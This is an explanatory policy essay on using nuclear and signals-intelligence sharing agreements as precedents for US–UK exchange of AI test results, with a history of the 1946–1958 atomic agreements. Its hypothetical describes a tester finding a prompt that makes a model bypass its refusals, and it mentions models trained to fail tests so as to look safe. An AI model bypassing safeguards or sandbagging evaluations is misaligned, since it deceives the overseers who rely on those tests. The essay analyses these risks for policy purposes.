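# Nuclear and intelligence-sharing agreements as precedents for exchanging AI test results between governments

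## What AI testing institutes find and how governments share secrets

A national AI testing institute is a government body that tests advanced AI systems, mainly to learn whether they could help someone build a weapon, break into computer networks or do other serious harm. Some of its findings are themselves dangerous. A report on how to get past a model's safeguards would help the developer repair them, but would also help a criminal bypass them. A government that wants to warn an ally about such a discovery has to share secret information while keeping control over who else sees it and how it is used.

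Britain and the United States have long shared secrets in other fields. They have exchanged nuclear weapons information since 1958 under the US–UK Mutual Defence Agreement. Their codebreaking agencies have shared signals intelligence, meaning intercepted communications, since 1946 under the UKUSA agreement. The Five Eyes alliance with Canada, Australia and New Zealand grew out of that agreement. Both arrangements are possible models for exchanging AI test results.

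### The British and American institutes

The British institute opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced its present name, the AI Security Institute (AISI), in February 2025. Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud. AISI describes itself as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, with over 100 technical staff.

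Its American counterpart began as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In June 2025, according to NIST, the Commerce Secretary re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Since the autumn of 2026 it has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though older documents call it CAISI. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI, and *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen, 2024), a NASA page since updated, links the change of vocabulary to an executive order of 29 September 2026. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report, puts the center's funding at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget.

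Much of both institutes' work is testing models before general release. The developer gives testers access to the model, and they set it tasks, try to bring out the most it can do, attack its safeguards and tell the developer what they found. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities this way, but note that it has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. CAISSI also relies on voluntary agreements with developers, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports three of these, which followed earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. The institutes do not need a developer's permission to test models that anyone can download, and CAISSI has assessed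 several Chinese ones.

### Five kinds of finding

Test findings vary widely in how dangerous they are, as a hypothetical case shows. Suppose the British institute receives an American company's new model three weeks before launch. The testers set it ten simulated break-ins to computer networks, and it completes two. When they give it better tools, more attempts and a worked example, it completes seven. One tester then discovers a prompt that makes the model plan real attacks, which it was trained to refuse. During the last exercise, the model also finds a real, previously unknown flaw in widely used server software.

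The headline score is seven out of ten. An American official can use it to judge how urgent the matter is and compare it with the results of American tests. Institutes can often publish such scores because a thief learns little from them except that the model is worth misusing. The AI Security Institute, for instance, has published its finding that recent open-weight models (those anyone can download) match the hacking ability of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. It gives allies a rough estimate of how soon an ability seen in a closed model will be available to everyone.

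Even harmless results are not always published, though. ABC News reported in November 2026 that the American institute had stopped publishing its research, and that Congress had begun asking in August why its reports on the safety of certain systems had stopped. The institute still issues guidance, including a new draft on evaluation practices that NIST lists as open for comment until February 2027. But a foreign partner may now need an arrangement with the US government to get even a test score.

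The ten exercises and their solutions are the test items. With them, a partner can run the same test on other models and compare the results. Theft does damage more slowly here than elsewhere. A developer who obtained the exercises could train a model to do well on them, or to fail them and so look safe, and later scores would then be a poor measure of the model's real ability. The usual defence is to keep the items from developers. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, describes an American scheme that grades models on exclusive data. Some items are also dangerous in themselves, such as a set of questions and correct answers about making a pathogen spread more easily, which could partly serve as instructions for doing so.

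The elicitation method, which consisted of the tools, the extra attempts and the worked example, raised the score from two to seven. A partner who has only the score cannot tell whether a difference between British and American results comes from the model or from the skill of the testers. Having the method lets the partner settle this and apply the method to other models. A thief could also apply it to other models, including those already downloaded, where no developer can step in. The software for running tests is much less sensitive than what testers load into it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that AISI gives away its testing framework, Inspect, and that several other national institutes use it.

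A prompt that gets past the model's refusals is a working safeguard bypass. An American tester could try it on other companies' models, and officials could stop relying on a safeguard that doesn't work. But a thief could use it immediately, without special skill, until the developer fixed the weakness. Both institutes look for such bypasses in real systems. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes looking for weaknesses in Anthropic's and OpenAI's models alongside the American institute, using non-public tools and safeguard details that the companies supplied. A report on a bypass may therefore contain a company's secrets as well as a government's.

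The flaw in the server software is different because it lies in a product that belongs to neither the AI developer nor either government. Models now find many such flaws. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) credits two pilots with helping to find and fix over a thousand potential vulnerabilities across British government systems. A government told of the server flaw can protect its own machines, but it can also keep quiet and use the flaw to spy, as intelligence agencies sometimes do. This gives the government sharing the flaw a reason to hesitate, even with a close ally. A thief who learns of the flaw can break into every machine that still has it. Lasting safety depends on telling the software's maker, so it makes sense for two governments to keep this kind of secret only for a short time.

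A hazardous finding is a test result, test item or method whose disclosure could help someone cause serious harm. The bypass and the server flaw clearly qualify. The elicitation method probably does, test items sometimes do, and a headline score almost never does. An exchange that treated all five alike would either withhold scores that could be public or share bypasses too widely.

### How a government keeps control of a secret

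The tester describes the bypass in a two-page note. An official must then decide whether to classify it, that is, to mark it legally as secret. American officials choose between Confidential, Secret and Top Secret based on how much disclosure would damage national security. Britain uses Official, Secret and Top Secret, with Official covering ordinary government business. If the official marks the note Secret, rules determine which computers may hold it, how it may be sent and who may read it.

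A reader needs a clearance, which the government grants after a background check, and a need to know, meaning that the person's job requires this particular information. An American naval officer with the highest clearance but no connection to AI testing has no right to see the note. The engineer at the AI company who could repair the weakness has no right to see it either without a clearance. This is a serious drawback of classifying AI findings, because the people best placed to act on them often work outside government. It may be one reason to keep some testing unclassified, and NIST assigns CAISI to lead "unclassified evaluations" of dangerous capabilities. A hazardous finding can therefore be unclassified, in which case it lacks the legal protection that classification brings.

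Before the note can go abroad, a British official must make a release decision, which formally determines whether this particular item may go to this particular foreign partner. If the official approves, the American institute receives the note, and two further rules then apply.

Originator control means that whoever produced information decides who else may receive it. Officials elsewhere in the American government might want the note. The American institute leads a taskforce on AI and national security whose partners include the Defense and Energy departments and the National Security Agency, America's signals intelligence service. NIST reports that the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies by May 2026. Many participants have clearances and could show a need to know. If the note carries an originator-control marking, the American institute must still ask London before passing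 it to them.

Under the third-party rule, if Canadian testers ask Washington for a copy of the note, Washington may not send one without permission from Britain, which supplied it. The supplier is usually also the originator, but not always. If the British tester had built on a bypass that a Canadian colleague shared in confidence, Canada would be the originator of that part, and Britain would have needed Canada's permission before sending anything to Washington.

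Both rules have limits that matter more for AI than for most secrets. They restrict passing information on, but an American tester who has read the note cannot forget the trick when the next model arrives. They also do not bind someone who finds the same thing independently. Anyone with access to the model can experiment with wordings, so an American might well discover the bypass a week later and would have no obligation to Britain.

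### Four kinds of agreement

These rules do not require Britain to send the note. Whether it has to depends on what the two governments have signed, and governments commonly use four kinds of instrument.

A memorandum of understanding records what two bodies intend to do together. Britain normally treats one as a political promise without legal force, while American lawyers judge whether it is binding more by its wording than its title. The two institutes have had one since April 2024. Under a non-binding memorandum, the British institute may send the note but has no legal duty to. The memorandum cannot override either country's secrecy laws, so a classified note still needs a release decision and a secure route.

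A general security agreement is a treaty setting out how two governments protect each other's classified information. The British and American governments made theirs on 14 April 1961 and have amended it since. Such agreements commonly require the recipient to protect information about as well as the supplier does, to use it only for the agreed purpose, and to share it with third countries only if the supplier consents. Later US–UK agreements refer back to the 1961 agreement for the rules on storing, handling and transmitting classified material. The 1961 agreement also lets each country rely on the other's vetting, so people with British clearances may have access to classified American defence equipment and technical data in line with its terms.

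A general security agreement does not compel anyone to share. Britain could honour the 1961 agreement in full and never send Washington an AI finding. If Britain sends a finding marked Secret, the United States must protect it, but the agreement does not cover unclassified findings from the institute, however dangerous their contents. The two sides need another promise to keep those confidential.

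British and American officials kept the two functions separate well before 1961. Two 1950 papers on military secrets, published by the U.S. State Department, show this. The first is a policy statement favouring "full and frank interchange to the greatest practicable degree", except in certain fields the two sides had already declared. The second is a separate security agreement between the chiefs of staff. Under the first paper, either government could also exclude a newly developed field by notifying the other. A similar clause today would let a government stop sharing a whole category of AI findings just as that category became of interest.

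A subject-specific agreement goes further by creating a duty to share within a defined field. The standard example is the 1958 agreement, whose current wording, from the *UK USA Amendment Agreement Atomic Energy Mutual Defense Purposes* (2024), commits each party to communicate or exchange specified atomic information, but only if the originating party judges that cooperation serves its own defence and security. A similar AI agreement would oblige Britain to consider sharing the note and give American officials grounds to complain if such notes never came, but Britain would still decide whether to share this one.

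An intelligence alliance requires the most sharing. Its members' agencies routinely exchange a whole stream of material, and under the UKUSA agreement they withhold material only as an exception. In a similar alliance for AI testing, the note would go to Washington unless somebody in London had grounds to stop it.

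## What the institutes exchange today and who controls it

Britain and the United States have so far published only a memorandum of understanding on exchanging AI test results, the weakest of these instruments. It links the two institutes but does not bind the companies that own the models or the White House. In 2026, those companies and the White House decided which models British testers could examine before release.

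### The 2024 memorandum

Gina Raimondo, then US Commerce Secretary, and Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, signed the memorandum in April 2024, when both institutes were months old. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*, the institutes planned to build a common approach to testing, carry out at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model and explore staff exchanges. The two countries would also share "vital information about the capabilities and risks" of AI models, along with basic research on AI safety. AISI's one-line summary includes a more ambitious plan for the institutes to share access to models.

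The institutes could not keep that last promise by themselves. An institute can send its partner a test result its own staff produced, but an unreleased model belongs to the company that built it. That may be why the two sides committed only to a joint test on a publicly accessible model. They have since tested unreleased models together, with the developers' consent.

The memorandum covers some of the five kinds of finding better than others. A headline score is plainly information about capabilities, and a safeguard bypass is information about a risk, so both fit. Two institutes can hardly build a common approach to testing without showing each other some test items and elicitation methods. A flaw in somebody else's server software fits less well, because it is a fact about the server, not the model that found it. The announcement includes no rules on how a recipient should store a hazardous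 finding or who else may see it, and an official would want to know both before deciding whether to send a bypass abroad.

The memorandum also creates no duties that a court would enforce. It states that the institutes "intend" to run a joint test and will be "exploring" staff exchanges. Donelan left office within four months of signing and Raimondo within ten, and the American institute has since changed its name twice. Their successors can decide whether to honour the memorandum.

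The *Financial Times* described the partnership as modelled on the one between GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and the American National Security Agency (NSA), in a report of the signing that *Ars Technica* also carried. The comparison is fair for working habits, since the institutes wanted common methods, staff on loan to each other and frequent contact, all of which the two agencies have. The legal arrangements are quite different, because the UKUSA agreement makes sharing the default for GCHQ and the NSA, while the institutes share when they choose to.

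The comparison is also imperfect because GCHQ intercepts communications itself and would still have something to trade if Washington stopped cooperating. The British institute's most valuable input is early access to the leading models, most of which come from American companies.

### Britain's partnerships with other allies

Britain has since made AI security arrangements with other countries, including Australia in May 2026, Germany in June and Canada in October. The Canadian one renews a partnership from May 2024. Under the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the two governments plan regular exchanges on frontier model capabilities, emerging risks and evaluation methods. They will also work on common security standards, and explore staff exchanges and coordinated tests.

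The partnership between the UK and Canada does not bind either government. The Cabinet Office published it as a news story that describes plans. If Canada heard nothing from the UK for a year, it could complain, but it could not claim that the UK had broken an obligation.

The Canadian arrangement goes further on classified material than the published account of the American memorandum. The two governments intend to improve information sharing, "including through appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting". This is sensible because the Five Eyes countries already have secure networks, cleared staff and settled rules for secret material, so Britain and Canada do not have to create their own for AI. But those channels mainly serve intelligence and security agencies. If GCHQ sent its Canadian counterpart details of a way to bypass a model's safeguards, they would still have to reach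 someone at the Canadian AI Safety Institute with the clearance to read them and the skill to use them.

The same shortcut is open to Australia, which belongs to the Five Eyes, but not to Germany. A British official with a bypass that mattered to all three partners could send it to two of them through the Five Eyes but would need a separate route for Germany.

American companies and the US government can also restrict what these partners share. Before Britain could send Canada a report on a way to bypass the safeguards of an American company's unreleased model, it might need the company's agreement, and the US government's permission if American testers had contributed.

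### The developers' agreements

The American institute signed its first voluntary agreements with developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. NIST announced that the agreements would give the institute access to major new models before and after public release. The institute also planned to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements "in close collaboration with" the British institute. The later agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI also provide for reviews before release (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

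Each of these agreements is between one government body and one company, so the other government gains no right to a model or its test results. A company that lends out an unreleased model will also want to limit who learns about it, for both commercial and safety reasons. So even when both governments are willing to share, one may need the developer's consent before it can give a finding to the other.

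A developer has good reasons to cooperate with both institutes, since it gets skilled testing and some credit for openness, but it has less reason to resist its own government on a foreign institute's behalf. The British arrangements had worked for nearly three years before anyone seriously tested whether a developer would do so.

### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an order that moved the most sensitive American testing closer to the intelligence agencies. It gave the Treasury Secretary, the Director of the NSA and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks, 60 days to set up two things.

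One was a classified benchmarking process, a secret set of tests of how good AI models are at advanced hacking. Officials would use it to set a threshold, and any model above it would become a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director (the president's chief adviser on cybersecurity), the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and defence officials. The Commerce Department only advises on the scheme's design, through NIST. The British institute's partner under the 2024 memorandum is part of NIST, so it neither leads the process nor decides its outcome.

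The other was a voluntary framework for developers. A company can ask the government whether a model it is building will count as covered. If so, it can give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to "other trusted partners", and then work with officials to choose those partners. Trump ruled out using this part of the order to create a compulsory licence or require approval before release. Officials completed the framework in August but did not publish it.

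The order allows officials to share the assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", but it has no provision for sharing them with foreign governments, including allies. Another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers, so an American agency that could lawfully give a classified assessment to Britain before June 2026 still can. But someone has to decide whether to release each assessment, and the order gives them no reason to decide quickly or at all.

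If the British AI Security Institute wants to know how a particular model scored, its usual contacts at NIST may not have the result, or may not have the authority to share it. The NSA does have that authority, and it has a close British partner in GCHQ. GCHQ could read an assessment the NSA sent it, but under originator control it would need the NSA's permission before passing it to the institute, which is in a different department. This route is plausible because the institute already works with GCHQ's defensive arm, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), but it is slower than an email between the two testing teams.

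The need to protect company secrets also restricts what can be shared. Under the order, federal access to a covered model comes with confidentiality, intellectual-property and nondisclosure requirements. An American official could therefore have security clearance to send an assessment abroad but lack the company's permission to disclose what is in it.

Alternatively, the British institute could ask to become one of the trusted partners and run its own tests. The order does not restrict that group to Americans, although its stated purpose is to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure and does not include comparing results with allies. The drawback is that British testers would have to wait until the US government's access period ended. If a company finishes a model on 1 March and gives the US government the full 30 days, British testers would get about a week before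 a public launch planned for 7 April, or two days before one planned for 2 April.

The benchmarking process also covers only hacking ability. A partner that wants American results on biological weapons or on ways around a model's safeguards needs another channel, and the 2024 memorandum remains the natural starting point.

The order also told the Treasury Secretary to form a separate clearinghouse for software flaws with AI companies and the operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse would find and confirm flaws, then coordinate repairs. Britain would benefit once a repair was ready, because British hospitals and banks run much of the same software. But in the days or weeks before then, the Americans in the clearinghouse would know about the flaw and the British government might not.

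### The access disputes of 2026

The first dispute began in June, the same month as the order, when the US government barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to two of its models. It later eased the restriction. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, citing Bloomberg, describes a block on releasing the company's latest models "to any foreign national". Read literally, that treats a British government tester with a high security clearance like an anonymous customer. Under the 1961 security agreement, by contrast, each country accepts the other's vetting of its own people. But that agreement covers classified government information, and commercial AI models are not usually classified.

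OpenAI's testing arrangements with Britain seem to have continued through the summer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report dated 3 September, has sections on the British institute's evaluations of the model's alignment (whether it behaves as its makers intend) and of how easily people can monitor its reasoning.

Anthropic took a different course that month with Mythos 5.1. On 9 September Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reported that the British institute had not received the model for testing before release. It was the first Anthropic model to bypass the institute in this way. Anthropic sells its most capable model in two forms. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which describes the current version, Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity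 and biology and is open to everyone, while Mythos goes to approved organisations that need those abilities for legitimate work. The company's announcement of Mythos 5.1, as Stan quotes it, described the model as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". Anthropic added that it was working with the US government to widen access, including to international partners, as fast as it could.

The reason became clearer on 24 September, two days after Trump met Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, at the United Nations. Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British institute until the US government had tested them. The Office of the National Cyber Director made the request, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg the next day. By then, Anthropic had twice declined within a month to submit a model for British testing,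 according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026).

A senior American official gave Politico two reasons. The government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners, and it was entitled to go first "because they're American companies". The official added that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

The security argument has some merit. A model that is very good at finding flaws is most dangerous before defenders have used it on their own networks, and every additional organisation that holds it could leak it. A short American head start reduces that risk. But the argument is weaker when applied to Britain than to most countries. The British institute looks for the same dangers, and whatever it finds in widely used software would also help American defenders. A delay also leaves British networks exposed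 for longer, and American companies and armed forces depend on some of them.

The second reason is a claim of ownership, not a security concern, and would apply even to a model that posed no danger. Officials could use it to justify a longer delay, or conditions on access, whenever the two governments disagreed about something else.

It is hard to check whether the policy covered every model. The British tests in OpenAI's September report don't disprove that it did, because American testers may have finished first. The White House made a request, not an order, so the companies could have refused, at the risk of falling out with a government that regulates them and buys from them. Anthropic appears to have complied.

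The British government responded mildly in public. Henry de Zoete, who runs the institute, acknowledged that it lacked access to Anthropic's model. The *Telegraph* reported that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, privately lobbied Washington to change its position. On 11 October it reported that the Trump administration had dropped the request. According to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, American developers could now give Britain early access without coming into conflict with the administration. The White House and the two companies did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions.

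Narayan confirmed the change in London on 12 October. The minister said Britain had worked closely with the United States to keep its access and was "very confident" of being able to test the latest models. According to Stan, Narayan was more guarded when Bloomberg asked whether the deal would last, saying that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". This caution seems right, because the British public learned of the reversal from a newspaper and a speech, and a future minister could not hold Washington to either. The episode lasted a few weeks, far less than the cut-off in nuclear cooperation after the Second World War, but Britain had no more formal protection than it had then.

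### The models released in November

Both companies released major models in November 2026, so the promise soon faced a test.

The UK institute tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI's safety report, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), is dated 17 November, four days after the testing ended.

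The evidence that Anthropic also gave early access is less direct. It released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Two days later, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of Anthropic's safety report for the models, listed a section on testing by the British institute. Two days would hardly have been enough to do the testing and write it up, so the institute very probably had the model before release.

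The OpenAI test shows the value of early access. The institute and the security firm SpecterOps had spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy, and the NCSC had reviewed its design. Unlike earlier test networks, it had no deliberate weak path for the model to find, and it followed many of the practices that security experts recommend. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, the fastest taking 5 hours and 18 minutes and costing about $50 in model usage. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 completed attempts, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. De Zoete had expected the network to withstand attack for much longer.

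AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes tests run with the models' cyber safeguards disabled, so the results do not show what an ordinary user could do. Switching the safeguards off requires the developer's help. An institute that waited for the public launch would start later and would also be testing a version that refuses many of the tasks, so it could mistake a good safeguard for a lack of ability. The government would then underestimate the danger if someone stole the model or found a way past the refusals.

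A typical successful break-in took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours. Testers can run attempts side by side, but even at the newer model's speed, four days allow only a few rounds of studying the results, improving the tools and trying again. If the White House had still been asking for a hold in November, and the hold had delayed the model's arrival by a week, the British test would have started on the day OpenAI published its safety report.

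### What neither government has promised

On 1 December the institute published its success rates, times and costs, which American officials could read like anyone else. It also judged that the results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models had reached the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. This gives the US government a useful second government's opinion on an American product at no cost.

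An American team that wanted to run Zero Energy on another company's model would need the network and advice on how to use it. Britain might gladly provide both, given the 2024 memorandum and the benefit to the British institute if its tests become the common standard. But Britain could also decline, perhaps for fear that developers would learn what was in the test, and the Americans would have no agreement that required it to share.

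The same is true in the other direction, with more at stake for Britain. If the NSA's classified tests showed that a model could break into the control systems of power stations, American officials could warn the British government the same day, wait until the problem was fixed, or say nothing. Neither the general security agreement nor UKUSA was written for such a case. The general security agreement would protect the warning once American officials sent it. UKUSA might offer a route for sending it, if officials decided that an AI test result was signals intelligence or close enough to it.

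On the public record, British testers get early access to the leading American models only while the developers are willing and the White House does not object. No published agreement requires the British or American government to tell the other about a hazardous finding, even one that endangers the other's citizens. The two governments may have a private understanding on access and disclosure. They kept the text of the UKUSA agreement secret for more than sixty years, so the lack of a public document is weak evidence that no such understanding exists.

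## Getting the legal authority to share, 1946 to 1958

Before two governments promise to exchange AI findings, each needs to check that its own law allows the exchange. By the end of 1945 the United States had promised Britain nuclear cooperation several times, but in 1946 Congress passed a secrecy law that made most of that cooperation a crime. The two countries took twelve years to restore it.

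### The wartime promises

Britain might have got a better deal if it had been interested sooner. In 1941, when British scientists believed they led the field, President Roosevelt proposed a joint project. The British showed no enthusiasm, according to Andrew Brown in a chapter published by Harvard's Belfer Center. A year later, the American effort had grown into the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, while the British programme, code-named Tube Alloys, had made little progress.

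Roosevelt and Winston Churchill merged the two projects in August 1943 under the Quebec Agreement, which also created a Combined Policy Committee to coordinate the work. Each country promised to get the other's consent before using the bomb against anyone or passing information about it to third parties. In September 1944 the two leaders agreed on a paper extending the cooperation beyond the war. Roosevelt died the following April. When a British representative raised the paper in June 1945, American officials could not find their copy. That November President Truman and the British and Canadian prime ministers promised "full and effective co-operation", but the Americans soon interpreted this as covering only basic research.

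Congress had approved none of these promises, and few of its members knew about the Quebec Agreement. This mattered little while the president ran the bomb project under wartime powers, but it became important when Congress began writing a permanent law.

### The McMahon Act

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, usually called the McMahon Act after its sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon, put American nuclear work under a civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). It also created a new legal category of secret, Restricted Data. The category covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing the uranium or plutonium that fuels them, or using that material to generate power, except what the AEC decided was safe to publish. Unlike most official secrets, which become secret when someone marks a document, Restricted Data is secret by law from the moment it exists.

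The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, reprinted in *Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and Amendments* (Udell, 1976), barred exchanging information with other nations on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. The Act dealt with weapons information through criminal penalties. Anyone who disclosed Restricted Data intending "to secure an advantage to any foreign nation" faced up to 20 years in prison. A court could impose death or life imprisonment only if the offender meant to injure the United States and the jury recommended it, although popular accounts often state that the Act threatened death for sharing secrets with allies. The 20-year penalty was enough to deter such sharing, because the Act made no exception for friendly nations. An American physicist who helped a wartime colleague with a British bomb would have been giving a foreign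 nation an advantage.

Any later treaty that the Senate approved, or agreement that Congress approved, would override the act. The Quebec Agreement did not qualify, because it came earlier and had never been submitted to Congress. Few in Washington wanted to make a new one. While Congress was debating the bill, British authorities had arrested Alan Nunn May, a physicist who had passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union.

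### The 1948 understanding and the Fuchs case

Britain began building its own bomb, but it still had uranium ore that the Americans needed. Ore from the Belgian Congo was piling up in Lancashire under a wartime sharing arrangement. In January 1948 the two governments and Canada reached a limited understanding, known as the modus vivendi. The United States got all the Congo's output for two years and a claim on up to 2,547 tons of the British stockpile. Britain also gave up its right to be consulted before the Americans used nuclear weapons. In return, the Americans agreed to exchange information in nine areas, including health and safety, the design of some reactors and ways of detecting distant nuclear explosions.

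These topics did not involve weapon design, so American officials could discuss them without asking Congress to change the law. The work on detection was especially useful because both countries wanted to know when the Soviet Union tested a bomb.

By 1949 a larger agreement seemed possible. The Americans offered to make bombs available if Britain curtailed its own programme. The British, unwilling to rely on another country for such weapons, proposed to limit the programme instead. Then, on 2 February 1950, British police arrested Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had worked on the American bomb as part of the British team and passed secrets about it to the Soviet Union. The talks collapsed, partly because of the arrest. Lewis Strauss, an AEC member who later became its chairman, and two influential senators already opposed the proposal, and the case gave them a powerful argument.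 They gained another in 1951, when Donald Maclean, a British diplomat who had sat on the Combined Policy Committee, defected to Moscow.

The exchange of atomic intelligence continued largely as before, which suggests that a narrow working arrangement can survive a scandal that ends a more ambitious negotiation.

### The 1954 Act and the 1955 agreement

Britain tested its first atomic bomb in October 1952, but the test alone did little to change American limits on nuclear sharing. A month later the United States tested a hydrogen device, which uses an atomic explosion to set off a far more powerful fusion reaction. Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the nuclear programme, saw little to gain from sharing with a partner several years behind.

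A Soviet test in August 1953 had more effect, prompting President Eisenhower to tell Congress that the McMahon Act was obsolete. The U.S. Department of State's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1952–1954, National Security Affairs, Volume II* reprints a National Security Council policy statement that favoured telling selected allies more once Congress had revised the law, so that they could plan their own defence and would stand by the United States in a crisis. The statement excluded information on weapon design and manufacture. In June 1954 John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, told the Joint Committee that the restrictions had become "a real handicap" in working with allies, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atom Secrets Exchange*.

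Congress passed a new Atomic Energy Act that August. The president could now authorise the Defense Department to give allies the Restricted Data they needed to plan their defence, train their forces and judge what enemies could do with atomic weapons. Allies could learn a weapon's size, weight, shape and explosive power, and how to deliver it, but only if the AEC and the Defense Department first agreed that these details would reveal nothing important about the weapon's nuclear components.

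The UK Government's *Agreement for Co-operation regarding Atomic Information for Mutual Defence Purposes* (1955) put these powers to use. Each government would supply information "from time to time", as it judged necessary, and could limit who saw it. The recipient could use the information only for defence plans, and could pass it to a third country only if the supplier expressly agreed and had already given that country the same information. Neither side could transfer weapons or nuclear material. The agreement therefore let Britain find out whether an American bomb would fit Royal Air Force aircraft, but not how the bomb worked.

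Even this narrow law could be read in different ways. In 1956 the administration agreed to give Britain nuclear submarine technology, after the attorney general had advised that the 1954 Act allowed it. Senator Anderson (1956), the Joint Committee's chairman, conceded in a letter to Eisenhower that the administration had acted in good faith on a valid legal opinion. But the committee disagreed with that opinion, and with an election approaching, Eisenhower withdrew the offer. An exchange that government lawyers have approved can still be abandoned if the legislators who oversee it read the law differently.

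### Sputnik and the 1958 amendment

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite. The launch showed Americans, who had assumed they led in technology, that they did not lead in at least one field. Six days later Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, wrote to Eisenhower to propose pooling the two countries' resources, and he flew to Washington that month. Eisenhower promised to ask Congress to change the law.

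Macmillan had reason to worry about how competent Britain looked. A reactor at Windscale, in north-west England, caught fire on the day he wrote his letter, and he later had spare copies of the official report destroyed. The hydrogen bomb programme was also struggling. Tests in the Pacific that May and June had yielded only about 0.3 and 0.2 megatons (a megaton is a million tons of TNT). The designers finally got the result they wanted on 8 November 1957, two weeks after the Washington talks, in a test called Grapple X.

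The administration sent its proposals to Congress in January 1958. Strauss had advised making them vague enough to give the president wide discretion without alarming the Joint Committee. Its members still questioned the proposals closely, particularly about whether sharing would help more countries acquire nuclear weapons. The bill that the House passed on 19 June added a requirement that weapons data go only to a nation that had made "substantial progress" on its own. Eisenhower signed the bill on 2 July, and the two governments signed the 1958 agreement the next day.

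The U.S. Congress's *Public Law 85-479* (1958) set these conditions for sharing weapons data with an ally:

- The ally had made substantial progress in developing atomic weapons.
- It needed the data to improve its ability to design, develop or make them.
- It was making "substantial and material contributions" to mutual defence under an international arrangement.
- The president had determined that the cooperation, and the release of the data in question, would promote American defence and security without unreasonable risk.
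- The two governments had an agreement that set out the scope and duration of their cooperation, and the ally had guaranteed to protect the data and not pass it on without permission.

The president then had to submit the agreement to Congress, which had 60 days to block it by a vote of both houses. Congress cut the period to 30 days for 1958, and the agreement took effect on 4 August.

Officials still needed a determination from the president before they could share information. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Letter From Acting AEC Chairman to Eisenhower*, on 19 August the AEC and the Defense Department sent him a list of what they proposed to discuss at the first meetings and asked for that determination.

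The statute did not define "substantial progress", but the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy did in its report on the bill. An ally had to be able to make a variety of weapons with its own laboratories, factories, test site and trained staff, which required far more than a few test explosions. Only Britain met this standard. After France's first two tests, a French official asked whether they made a difference, and John McCone, Strauss's successor, referred him to the law and the committee's report, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Despatch From the Embassy in France to the Department of State*. In 1961 the committee considered an agreement with France, but it resembled those with West Germany, Italy and other NATO allies, not the British one.

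Congress wanted the test mainly to avoid helping more countries build nuclear weapons. Britain already had them, so giving it designs would improve an existing arsenal. Dulles also feared that favouring Britain would complicate relations with other allies, and the test let the administration tell them that the same rule applied to everyone.

### Why the United States agreed

Eisenhower made his promise in October 1957, before Britain's Grapple X hydrogen bomb test, so the British bomb does not easily explain it. The bomb mattered more in Congress, where members worried less about British leaks once Britain had built its own hydrogen bomb and the Soviet Union seemed to be ahead anyway.

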